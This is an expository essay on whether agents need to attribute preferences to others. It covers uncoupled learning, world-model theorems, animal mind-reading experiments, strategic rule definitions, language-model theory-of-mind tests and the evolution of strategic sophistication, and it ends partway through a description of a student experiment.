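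Knowing everyone's payoffs does not remove all the difficulties either. Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove proved in 2023 that in one game with two players and three acts each, no process, coupled or not, converges to equilibrium in the sense their theorem requires. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the game is degenerate, meaning that it depends on numerical coincidences among the payoffs, and that the theorem requires a strong, uniform kind of convergence to whole connected sets of equilibria. If we ask only that play end at some equilibrium, a process that heads straight for one succeeds in every game.

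That process requires the players to find the equilibrium first, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly in all games. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if players could quickly work out each step of a process that always reaches an equilibrium, there would also be a quick way to compute equilibria. They prove versions of this for particular kinds of process, but the general conjecture remains open. If it is true, even players who knew everything about one another's preferences would lack a practical rule that always led them to equilibrium.

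In quantum games a player can fail for another reason. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, study games in which a strategy is the state of a quantum system and each player receives physical copies of the other's state. As in Domcord I, one player, Bob, has a dominant strategy and the other, Alice, has to respond to it. In an ordinary game she could watch what he did and choose her best response in the next round. Here her best response is a kind of mirror image of his state, and no physical device can turn an unknown state into its mirror image.

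Alice needs memory to learn to respond correctly, even in a family of only four such games. Two bits are enough, because she can guess which of the four states Bob is using, test the guess on each new copy, and prepare the right response from the description of the guessed state. If his state could be any pure state of the simplest quantum system, and he keeps playing the same one, no finite memory is enough for her to converge exactly. If she knew Bob's payoffs, she would know which state to prepare, so here information about what he wants would replace an observation she can't fully use.

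### What ignorance of preferences rules out

If A doesn't know the others' preferences, no smooth, memoryless rule without randomness will reliably lead her and the others to a Nash equilibrium in every game. In large games, reaching one may also take impractically long. But both limits apply to a group of learners reaching an equilibrium together. A needs only a good response to what the others are doing, and if B has regular habits, she can find one whether or not his habits are best for him. If he keeps going to the café out of forgetfulness when the library would suit him better, his behavior rules out an equilibrium, but she should still go to the café.

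Even where the limits apply, the learners lack information about preferences, which they could use without having the concept of a preference. A rule that takes B's payoffs as input is coupled, even if the agent following it doesn't think of those numbers as representing what B wants. The theorems on uncoupled learning therefore do not show that an agent needs to think of others as having preferences.

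The successful learning rules also don't give A everything that Morton's oracle does. The oracle tells her the best act on the first afternoon, but if she has to learn it, she may sit alone at the café a few times first. Once she has learned to go to the library, she knows what to do as long as B's habits stay the same, but she may not know where he would go if the library closed.

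## Recovering a model of the world from an agent's choices

A learner that keeps repeating one successful act may know very little about why that act works. An agent that does well at many different tasks has to know more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They ask an agent what it would do first in each of a long series of hypothetical tasks, and use its answers to work out how likely any act is to lead to any result. Morton's A questions her oracle in much the same way, though they do not mention Morton.

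### The agent and its tasks

The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process. It has finitely many states and acts, and taking act a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities stay the same over time. The agent has at least two acts and always sees the current state, and from any state it has some chance of reaching any other. A world model is an estimate of all the transition probabilities, with a bound on its error.

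The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these simple goals, or a choice between sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot's goal is either to carry out a series of repairs on a machine or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

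The agent is a policy that takes a goal and a history and returns an action. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 0.8 and δ is 0.25, for example, the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.6. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent does not choose at random, but they assume nothing else about how it works or how it was trained.

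### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose that whenever A goes to the library, she has a 0.7 chance of finding a window seat free. A questioner who doesn't know this figure can get it from her choices. He describes a task that involves ten trips to the library and that she can complete in either of two ways:

- She turns left as she first leaves home, and then finds a free seat on at most k of the ten trips.
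- She turns right as she first leaves home, and then finds a free seat on more than k of them.

The turn only signals which option she is taking. She can't affect how often a seat is free, so her chance of success depends on her choice of option, on k and on the 0.7:

| k | Chance of at most k free seats | Chance of more than k | Better first act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
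| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

As the questioner raises k from zero, a perfect agent switches from right to left at 7. He divides 7 by the number of trips, 10, and estimates the probability as 0.7. The estimate is exactly right partly by luck, since she would switch at the same point if the true probability were anywhere between about 0.65 and 0.74. More trips would narrow this range. The agent never has to make the trips, because the questioner needs only her first act in each hypothetical task. By repeating the procedure for every state, act and result, he can recover the whole model.

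Now suppose A is guaranteed to achieve only half the best success rate, so δ is 0.5. When k is 6 she may turn left, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65, and when k is 7 she may turn right. But when k is 5 or 8, the worse option succeeds too rarely for her to choose it. She must therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the questioner's estimate will be between 0.6 and 0.8.

In general, if P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

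|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The depth of the goals is n. Ten trips make a depth of 21, because each trip adds two steps and the signal adds one. With δ at 0.5, the error bound is about 0.2, twice the largest error possible in the example. Halving the bound requires about four times the depth. Greater depth can also make up for incompetence. An agent that achieves only 1 per cent of the best success rate at depth 2,001 has the same bound as a perfect agent at depth 21. The bound is less useful for rare events. If a seat were free only one time in a hundred, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 21 would be 0.03, so the agent might not distinguish "rarely" from "never".

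Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five acts. Their agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered model fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. These agents planned with an explicit model they had learned, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model that an agent already has. The claim that an agent built without an explicit model must also encode one rests on the proof.

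The proof shows what an agent's choices determine. Richens and colleagues say it does not show whether the agent uses the model to plan or what the agent knows. Morton's argument does not show these things either.

### Agents that look one step ahead

An agent whose goals all concern the next step doesn't need to encode a world model. If A only has to find a seat on her next outing, she needs to know whether the café or the library gives her the better chance, but not what either chance is. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, can't be used to put any bounds on the transition probabilities. They consider an environment where every act has the same effects, so any choice is best for every immediate goal, whether the chance of success is 0.01 or 0.99.

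Repeated trials help because they provide a scale, much as lotteries with known odds did when A wanted to measure the strength of B's preferences. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that lotteries work here too. Whether an agent bets for or against an event does not in general reveal the event's probability, since a perfect agent bets the same way at 0.6 as at 0.9. But if the agent chooses between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various odds, its choices do reveal the probability, even if the event is only one step away. Nayebi's result also requires the agent to do well only on average over the tasks, whereas Richens and colleagues' theorem requires a limit on its failures on each task.

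### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had made a similar claim in 1970. According to their good regulator theorem, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator is anything that keeps a system in an acceptable condition, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature.

Richens and colleagues object that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model because it assigns an act to each state. But the policy could assign the same act to every state, and would then contain no information about the environment. An agent with such a policy would fail the either-or tasks, where the right first act changes with k.

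Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the 1970 theorem covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex. They change what it means to have a model and prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator. For each internal state of the regulator, an observer lists the states the environment could be in while regulation continues to succeed, and treats that list as the regulator's beliefs. The paper shows that these beliefs change consistently as the regulator acts and receives information.

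By the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, even a doorstop has beliefs. It has only one internal state, so its belief never changes, unlike a detective's, which change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues accept this result, and say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. The theorem therefore makes it easy to attribute beliefs to a thing, but doing so may tell us nothing interesting about how the thing works.

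### Agents that randomise or cannot see where they are

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Richens and colleagues' theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between left and right would get at least half the best success rate on every task of this kind, and the questioner would learn nothing from its choices. When δ is below one half, the agent has to favour the better option whenever the difference is large enough, and the questioner looks for the point where the agent's preference changes. The error still shrinks as the depth grows, though the guarantee is weaker.

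Cifuentes also shows that simpler tasks can be more informative if the agent does not randomise. Suppose A can complete a task either by finding a free seat on each of her next three trips or by finding none on her next trip. Her chance of success is 0.343 with the first option and 0.3 with the second, so she takes the first. If the first option required four free seats in a row, its chance would fall to 0.240 and she would take the second. For a perfect agent, both choices fit only if the probability of a free seat is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

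The theorem also holds for agents that cannot see the true state, even though such an agent may never know where it is. It has no time limit, so it can wander at random until it happens to perform the right act in the right state. It only has to get its first act right, and which act is right depends on the transition probability. Cifuentes notes that this works only because the goals refer to true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the agent could choose perfectly without its choices depending on the transition probabilities.

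### When the environment includes another person

Now suppose A goes to the library to find B instead of a free seat. B is there on seven afternoons out of ten, whatever A does. Asking the same questions about ten trips gives the same answer, 0.7. The questioner can then use the recovered model to predict B as accurately as A's choices require.

In a Markov game, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses to describe several agents in one environment, the next state depends on everyone's acts together. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability of reaching s′ if A does a and B does b, and let σ(b | s) be the probability that B does b in state s. If σ is fixed, A faces these transition probabilities:

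P(s′ | s, a) = the sum, over B's acts b, of σ(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

B's preferences and beliefs matter to A only through σ and do not appear in this formula themselves. Many different minds could produce the same σ. B might love the library but miss the bus three times in ten. He might dislike it but have a job there, or he might have no preference and roll a die. The recovered model and A's best acts are the same in each case.

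Even B's response to A can remain unclear. Suppose he goes to the library with probability one half whether or not she phones him first. This could be because her calls never affect him, or because each call reverses what he would otherwise have done that day. Nayebi makes the general point that transition probabilities do not determine what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently.

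A questioner who wants to know B's preferences must make a further inference. Richens and colleagues distinguish three related problems. Planning finds a policy from an environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from an environment and a policy. Their own method finds the environment from a policy and its goals. In Domcord I, A does something like their method when she infers from her own best act that B will be at the library, and something like inverse reinforcement learning when she infers from his choice what he prefers. Inferring his preferences requires Morton's assumption that B chooses what is best for him, whereas Richens and colleagues need to assume competence only in the agent they question. They note that inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a goal only from best policies in several environments, which is why A needs her variants.

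Richens and colleagues suggest that world models learned in solitary tasks could support social cognition and, with further assumptions, reasoning about intentions. They think this might explain how such abilities arose without special pressure from social life. Their theorem gives this idea only limited support, because inferring what someone is trying to do from what happens would depend on those further assumptions.

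### When the others adapt

Nobody appears to have extended the theorem to agents that adapt to one another. The main obstacle is that each agent's environment changes as the others learn, so the transition probabilities are no longer fixed (paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Sometimes a fuller description of the state solves the problem. Suppose B goes to the library with probability 0.9 if A was there last time, and 0.3 if she wasn't. His behaviour seems to change with hers, but if the state includes where she last went, both probabilities are constant and the theorem applies. This will not work if B can learn something he never forgets. If A stands him up once and he never trusts her again, she cannot return to the earlier state, and the theorem requires that she always can.

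The relevant part of the state may also be hidden. Say B goes to the library with probability 0.9 if he has a book due and 0.2 if he doesn't, and looks the same either way. A bets each day on whether he will be there. If her memory does not distinguish the two cases, she must bet the same way in both, and in one of them she will often lose when she could have won. Nayebi proves that an agent that does well enough on average must remember such differences, provided its tasks test them often enough.

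*MetaMind* (2026) goes further, claiming that reliable prediction among several agents requires inferring their hidden goals and beliefs. Nayebi's theorem does not support a claim that strong. A's memory could record that B wants to avoid a fine. But she could place the same bets if her memory recorded only the date he last borrowed a book and she applied a behavioural rule, which links circumstances to acts without representing any mental state.

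The tasks can also change what B does. Suppose he sees which way A turns on leaving home, knows what it means, and wants to help. He comes to the library with probability 0.9 if she needs more than k meetings, and 0.1 if she needs at most k. Her two options are then symmetric, so over ten trips she switches at k = 5. A questioner who left B's knowledge out of the state would estimate the probability of a meeting at 0.5, although B never comes with that probability. The method assumes that the transition probabilities are the same for every goal, but B's help makes them depend on the option she is pursuing.

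Other changes affect B's incentives directly. If the library abolished fines, B might stop going if he went to avoid them, but would continue if he went out of habit. The recovered model can distinguish these cases only if the environment includes times with and without fines. Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. They conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. For A, the extra knowledge would include that fines bring B to the library, which she could know without thinking of him as wanting to avoid them.

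## Telling a concept of mind from a rule with the same effects

If A knows that fines bring B to the library, it may be hard to tell from her behaviour whether she thinks of him as wanting to avoid them. Researchers who study animals have the same difficulty. Monte, Robalino and Robson (2012), in *The Evolution of “Theory of Mind”*, take an example from Cheney and Seyfarth's observations of vervet monkeys. When two groups fight, a monkey on the losing side sometimes gives the alarm call for leopards when there is no leopard. All the monkeys run for safety, and the losers escape defeat.

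The caller may understand that the other monkeys are afraid of leopards, and exploit their fear. Or it may once have given the call by accident while losing a fight, found that it helped, and done the same in later fights. In the second case it only has to notice that it is losing, and needs no idea of what the other monkeys want or believe.

Changing the circumstances of the fight could rule out a simple habit, but not a more detailed one. Suppose the monkeys fight on thin branches that no leopard could reach. A monkey that was exploiting fear would have little reason to call, while a monkey with a simple habit would call anyway. But a monkey that kept quiet might just have a more detailed habit of calling when it is losing a fight on the ground. The same objection would apply to any further variant.

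### A rule for every attribution

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues have turned this reply into a general objection to experiments on animal minds. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes one such experiment, by Hare and colleagues, in which chimpanzees compete for food. A low-ranking chimpanzee watches someone hide food in an area it shares with a dominant one. The low-ranking chimpanzee is more likely to approach the food later if the dominant one did not see where it was hidden. Call and Tomasello concluded from experiments like this that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense but probably do not understand false beliefs.

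In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk doubt that such results show even this much. The low-ranking chimpanzee might have learned that dominant animals go for food if they were facing it when it was hidden. It could use this behavioural rule without any concept of seeing or knowing.

The objection is general because nobody observes mental states directly. Suppose an animal uses cues c to attribute a mental state f(c), then uses that state to make a prediction g(f(c)). Another animal could go straight from c to the same prediction, and the two would agree in every case, including cases no experimenter has thought of. Philosophers call this the logical problem. It applies to people too, since A can predict B's library visits from the due dates of his books alone.

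The logical problem reverses the direction of Morton's argument by starting with attributions and replacing them with rules. It shows that a matching rule exists, but not that an animal has such a rule or how it could have acquired one.

### One variable or many rules

Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, agrees with the sceptics that mind-reading must rest on observable behaviour and circumstances, since it is not telepathy. He therefore treats it as a special kind of behaviour-reading, distinguished by an intervening variable. This is an inner state that many different cues can produce and that affects many different responses.

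Suppose A can find out that B has a library book due in four ways: she sees the date stamp, he mentions it, the library sends a reminder, or he complains about fines. Knowing this helps her predict four things: he will go to the library, bring his bag, leave lunch early and refuse to lend her the book. If she linked each cue directly to each prediction, she would need sixteen rules. If she put one variable between the cues and the predictions, she would need only eight links, four from the cues to the variable and four from the variable to the predictions.

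In general, n cues and m predictions require n × m direct rules but only n + m links through a variable. With two of each, the numbers are equal, but the variable saves more links as cues and predictions are added. It also makes learning easier. If A discovers a fifth sign that B has a book due, she can add one link and make all four predictions from it, whereas without the variable she would need four new rules.

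The sceptics also claim to have the simpler account. *Snipping or Editing?* sets out the philosopher Elliott Sober's version of their reasoning. On the mind-reading hypothesis, the dominant chimpanzee's behaviour leads the low-ranking one to form beliefs about that behaviour, which lead to beliefs about the dominant's mind, which lead it to act. The behaviour-reading hypothesis is the same chain without the beliefs about the dominant's mind. It is simpler because it has fewer variables in a single chain, but by another measure Whiten's account is simpler, since it needs fewer connections across many situations.

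Neither count shows how an animal's brain works, because evolution and learning need not produce the simplest arrangement. But an experiment could help tell the two arrangements apart by teaching an animal that a new cue supports one prediction, then testing whether it immediately uses the cue for the others. If it does, it probably has a variable connecting the predictions, and if it has to learn each one separately, it probably does not.

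Even then, the variable might not represent anything mental. A could sort afternoons into "library days" and other days, and use this label to link all her cues to her predictions without thinking that B wants something. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, argue that someone could keep track of others' perceptions, knowledge and beliefs, within limits, without representing these states as such. Such a person could instead represent simpler states, such as registration, which Butterfill and Apperly defend as part of a theory of mind because it is an intervening variable in Whiten's sense. According to a comment in the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly*, however, an animal could track registration itself through cues in behaviour and circumstances, which brings back the logical problem.

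The label "library day" would also be inadequate if A had to distinguish what B wants from what he thinks. If someone moves B's book to another box while he is out, he still wants the same thing but now has a false belief about where the book is. To predict what he will do before and after he learns of the move, A has to combine one variable that stays fixed with another that changes. Two variables used this way are much closer to the ordinary concepts of wanting and believing than a single label for a kind of day is.

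### Looking for a decisive test

The philosopher Robert Lurz accepts that the usual experiments do not solve the logical problem, but he thinks better ones could. In his view, they must exclude the possibility that an animal is following a rule based on exactly the cues a mind-reader would use to attribute mental states. He and Carla Krachun proposed using cases where things appear different from how they are, because an animal that understood appearances could then make a prediction that the rule does not support.

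A test could use two grapes, a small one behind a magnifying glass and a large one behind a glass that makes things look smaller. A chimpanzee has looked through both glasses and knows the real sizes of the grapes, but has never watched another chimpanzee choose between them. A competitor can see the grapes only through the glasses. If the first chimpanzee considers how the grapes look to its competitor, it should expect the competitor to reach for the small one. If it has learned only that others go for the larger grape in their line of sight, it should expect the competitor to reach for the large one.

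Kano et al. (2019) used great apes' own experience in a similar way. They let some apes learn that a barrier was opaque, and others that a barrier which looked the same from a distance was see-through. The apes then watched a film in which someone went behind a similar-looking barrier while an object moved from its hiding place. Only the apes that had experienced the opaque barrier looked towards the old hiding place, as if expecting the person to search there. The person behaved the same way for both groups, so her behaviour could not explain the difference.

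In a related test, reported in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, ravens that had learned to look through a peephole hid food while they could hear another raven next door but not see it. They guarded their food as if someone were watching only when the peephole was open. A rule about where a competitor is facing could not produce this result, because no competitor was in view. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs, by contrast, failed to infer what someone else could see from what they themselves had seen through a barrier.

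These tests rule out many of the simpler explanations, though no test can rule out every conceivable rule. A sceptic can still describe the apes as following a rule: if a barrier stopped me from following an object by sight, someone behind it will go back to where the object was before. One could invent a rule like this for nearly any result. But the apes could not have learned this one by watching how people behave around that barrier. The rule also takes a limit on what the ape itself could see and applies it to someone else, which is a large part of what we mean by understanding that others see.

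### A boundary based on payoffs

Game theorists need a similar distinction when they model human players. In a common family of models, a level-0 player does not think about the others, and a player at each higher level responds to players one level below. Most studies assume that level-0 players choose at random, but the models fit people's choices better if level-0 players follow richer rules. In *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) tried to determine which rules count as not thinking about others.

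We can't tell from a rule's wording whether an agent who follows it is using a concept of mind. Suppose A always goes to whichever of two places gives her the higher average payoff, counting each of B's acts equally. The rule doesn't mention what she expects B to do, but it selects the same acts as a best response to the belief that he is equally likely to be at either place. She could follow it with or without that belief.

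Wright and Leyton-Brown look instead at what a rule depends on. For them, a rule gives a player's probability of choosing each act in every possible game. They call it strategic if it meets two conditions:

- **Other responsiveness:** in at least one pair of games where the player's own payoffs are the same and only the others' payoffs differ, the rule gives different behaviour.
- **Dominance responsiveness:** whenever an act is dominant in one game and another act dominates it in a second game, the rule gives different behaviour in the two games.

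The averaging rule is not strategic, because B's payoffs never affect it. The same is true of maxmin, which selects the act whose worst result is least bad. In Domcord I, A's worst result is 0 whichever act she chooses, so under maxmin she would choose at random whatever B wanted.

Now suppose A expects B to make mistakes, but less often when they would lose him more payoff, and she makes mistakes in the same way. In the standard version of this rule, called quantal best response, the probability of an act is proportional to exp(λu), where u is its expected payoff and λ is the player's sensitivity to differences in payoff. Let λ be 1 for both friends, and let A assume that B thinks she is equally likely to be at either place. His expected payoff is then 1.5 at the library and 0 at the café, so she expects him at the library with probability 0.82 and goes there herself with probability 0.78.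 This rule is strategic, because if his payoffs for the café and the library were swapped, her probability of going to the library would fall to 0.22 even though her own payoffs were the same.

The separation result describes the nonstrategic rules in another way. An elementary rule gives each outcome a single score based on the players' payoffs, such as A's own payoff or the sum of both players' payoffs, and then chooses using only those scores. But a single number can encode two payoffs. For example, interleaving the digits of 27 and 45 gives 2475, from which one can recover both. To rule this out, Wright and Leyton-Brown require that the score either depends on one player's payoff alone or, for each player, is sometimes the same for two outcomes that give that player different payoffs. They then prove that a dominance-responsive rule is strategic if and only if it is not elementary.

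Two small games show why. Suppose B's choice makes no difference to anyone's payoffs, and the score is the sum:

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| **A: café** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **A: library** | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |

Every outcome in both games has a score of 3, so a rule that uses only the scores must give the same behaviour in both. But A's dominant act is the café in the first game and the library in the second, so the rule is not dominance responsive and therefore not strategic. If the score were A's payoff alone, the rule would distinguish the games but could never respond to B's payoffs, so it would not be strategic either. Conversely, a dominance-responsive rule that is not strategic must ignore the others' payoffs, so the player's own payoff can serve as the score.

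Some elementary rules produce equilibrium play in particular games. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, A can work out her equilibrium strategy from her own payoffs. Wright and Leyton-Brown still count a rule that does this as nonstrategic, because it would treat every game as if the players were opponents.

The two conditions are deliberately weak, so classifying a rule as nonstrategic is more convincing than classifying it as strategic. Suppose A uses maxmin but breaks ties by choosing the act with the higher total of B's possible payoffs. In Domcord I she would go to the library, where his payoffs add up to 2, rather than to the café, where they add up to 1. Her rule is strategic by definition, though she uses it without predicting what he will do. If she always aimed for the outcome with the highest combined payoff, she would use his preferences in every choice, but her rule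 would be nonstrategic because she might ignore her own dominant act.

The definitions also take the payoffs as given. One could apply them to the vervet by asking whether it would still give the alarm among monkeys that did not fear leopards. If it would not, its behaviour would depend on what the others want. But the vervet could learn that they were unafraid only from how they behaved, so it might still be following a rule about cues.

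### Predicting without adapting

An agent can also predict others accurately but fail to act on those predictions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found this in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is how much less a player gets than the best policy would have got against the same partner.

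In the simplest test, a model played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Choosing each move equally often is the equilibrium strategy and protects a player from exploitation, but against this opponent it gives an average regret of 1 per round. The table includes a simple learning program for comparison. The last column shows the regret each player would have had if it had acted on its own predictions.

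| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if acting on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| LLAMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

LLAMA-2 and Mixtral predicted the opponent well but played badly. Even when Riemer and colleagues told another model, LLAMA-3 70B, what its opponent was about to do, its regret was 0.238, almost three times that of the simple program. But the prediction scores depend partly on the method of testing, since Mixtral's accuracy fell to 59.6 per cent when it had to answer a question about the next move instead of continuing a record of the game.

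The DeepSeek model, which its developers trained to reason before answering, had the opposite problem, playing better than it could have by relying on its predictions. But against a partner that responded to its moves in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it predicted 88.9 per cent of moves correctly and still had a regret of 4.789 per round. This newer type of model removed the original gap in the easiest games but introduced a different one. All these models are now well behind the strongest ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

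Designers can also connect prediction to action directly. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for a cooperative cooking game that infers a new partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, and selects one of several policies trained for different kinds of partner. This agent did better than one with a single policy for all partners.

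*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what language models infer about each other in conversation. Agents from two unnamed model families negotiated 160 times over five issues, and each agent had a private table of how much every issue was worth to it. The agents reached agreement in 96.2 per cent of negotiations. But on the one issue where both sides wanted the same thing, 76.6 per cent of the deals missed the best result for both, about as many as if the agents had picked at random from the deals that both would accept.

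Li and colleagues then gave the finished transcripts to a model and asked it what one of the negotiators wanted most. When it took the other negotiator's place, it was right 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. In another test, it read the same transcripts as an outsider with its own table of values. It was right 66.6 per cent of the time when its table matched the negotiator's and 51.6 per cent when its table was reversed. It seems to have filled gaps in the evidence with its own preferences. A single model answered all these questions, and its answers may not reflect whatever guided the agents during the negotiations. But if it did assume that others wanted what it wanted, it was still attributing preferences to them, even though it often attributed the wrong ones.

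## What attributing preferences gains in new situations, and what it costs

An agent that never attributes preferences to others avoids attributing the wrong ones, but without an oracle it has to learn what to do in each situation separately. This becomes a serious handicap if it keeps meeting new situations. Robalino and Robson (2016) argue in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* that this is why the ability to attribute preferences evolved.

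### Many games, few preferences

In the simplest version of their model, one player moves and another responds. Suppose two friends, A and B, have two envelopes, each containing two plans for the afternoon. A chooses an envelope, then B looks inside and chooses one of the two plans, which they carry out together. A knows how much she would enjoy each plan but not how much B would, though she sees which one he chooses.

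One day the left envelope contains a swim, worth 4 to A, and a game of chess, worth 1. The right envelope contains a film, worth 3, and a walk, worth 2. If B prefers swimming to chess, A should take the left envelope. Otherwise she should take the right. If she knows nothing about his preferences, both envelopes are worth 2.5 to her on average, and she has an even chance of choosing the wrong one. If chess were worth 2 to her and the walk 1, the left envelope would be better on average, but taking it would still be a mistake whenever B preferred chess to swimming and the film to the walk, which happens a quarter of the time if each preference is equally likely.

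Robalino and Robson call a player naive if she considers only her own payoffs in any game she has not played before. A sophisticated player remembers which of two plans B chose and uses this to predict his choice whenever the same two come up again. If A has seen him choose a swim over chess in another game, she knows which envelope to take today.

Now suppose there are 20 plans, and someone fills the four places in the envelopes at random, so that a plan can appear more than once. There are 20⁴ = 160,000 possible arrangements, but only (20 × 19)/2 = 190 pairs of plans for B to rank. If we exclude arrangements that repeat a plan, and count those that differ only in the order of the plans or envelopes as one, there are still 14,535 games. If someone adds a twenty-first plan, a naive player has 34,481 new arrangements to learn, and a sophisticated player has 20 new pairs.

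### How fast new outcomes can arrive

In the full model, the number of plans keeps growing. When there are n plans, the friends play about n^α games before the next one arrives, so a higher α gives players more time to learn. Large populations play the roles of A and B. Players are matched at random for each game, and strategies that earn more become more common.

Robalino and Robson prove that if α is between 1 and 3, almost everyone in A's position will eventually be a sophisticated player who makes the best response to B's preferences. Naive players die out, and so do sophisticated players who learn B's preferences but use them poorly.

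To see where the limits come from, suppose α is 2 and the stock holds 100 plans. The newest plan added 99 pairs, and B will make 10,000 choices before the next plan arrives, so a sophisticated A can keep up. A naive A can't, because there are 100 million possible arrangements and the friends will have played fewer than 340,000 games since the stock began to grow, so today's game is almost always new to her. If α were below 1, new pairs would arrive faster than B could choose between them, and sophisticated players would fall behind too. If α were 4, the friends would play 100 million games before the next plan arrived, and even a naive A would usually recognise the game.

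The gap is wider in longer games. If three players move in turn and each has two acts, the game has eight end points, and the first player can become familiar with her games only if α is above 7. A sophisticated first player still needs α to be above only 1, even though she has to learn the second player's preferences from choices he made knowing the third player's preferences.

Robalino and Robson give the naive players generous advantages. Naive players may play perfectly the second time they meet a game. Sophisticated players may play as badly as possible until they know the relevant preferences. They also never use transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers a swim to a film and a film to chess also prefers a swim to chess.

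In other ways the model makes preferences easy to learn. Everyone in B's position has the same preferences, which never change, so A can learn about him from strangers. B also has no reason to mislead her, because partners are random and the population is so large that one player's choices have no noticeable effect on what others learn. If he played with her every day, he might choose chess even though he would rather swim, so that she would take a different envelope the next day. Robalino and Robson think that sophisticated players could also adapt to occasional changes in preferences, which would increase their advantage, but they did not model this.

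The result still holds if being sophisticated lowers a player's payoff by a fixed amount in every game, provided the amount is small enough. In the swimming example, A gets 2.5 on average if she knows nothing about B. If she knows whether he prefers swimming to chess, she gets 4 half the time and 2.5 the other half, or 3.25 on average. Knowing his preference raises her average payoff by 0.75, so she would do better to guess if learning it lowered her payoff by more than that. The knowledge wouldn't help her at all if both plans in one envelope were better for her than both plans in the other. But sophisticated players may need less memory, because they store pairs rather than whole games.

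### A list of choices or a ranking

A sophisticated player in this model needs only a list with entries such as "swim over chess". Robalino and Robson say that it does not matter what the players think, or whether they think at all. They could be philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave like people but have no inner life.

A naive player also keeps a list, but of games. Kimbrough and colleagues accept that one could see a list of pairs as only a more flexible version of a list of games. They suggest that one might instead reserve the word "sophisticated" for players who use transitivity, which means they assume that B has a consistent ranking and draw conclusions about pairs B has never faced.

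She also learns much faster. Kimbrough and colleagues prove that the number of examples a player needs to reach a given level of reliability grows with the number of outcomes, N, at a different rate for each method:

| What the player learns | Examples needed grow in proportion to | If the number of outcomes doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Each game separately | N⁴ | 16 times as many |
| B's choice from each pair | N² | 4 times as many |
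| B's ranking, using transitivity | N | twice as many |

A ranking is closer than a list of pairs to what people usually mean by a preference. A ranking connects all of B's choices, so one surprising choice can change what A expects in many other cases. In Whiten's terms, it is an intervening variable, though like the label "library day" it need not represent anything mental.

### Whether people learn what others prefer

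Kimbrough and colleagues tested whether people learn in any of these ways. They recruited 174 students at Simon Fraser University for 20 sessions and put half in A's position and half in B's. Each session lasted 90 rounds and used seven outcomes, which allow 105 different games. Students had a new random partner in every round. They saw their own payoff for each outcome, but only a question mark in place of their partner's. The instructions explained that whenever one of their own payoffs reappeared, the partner's hidden payoff would be the same as before.

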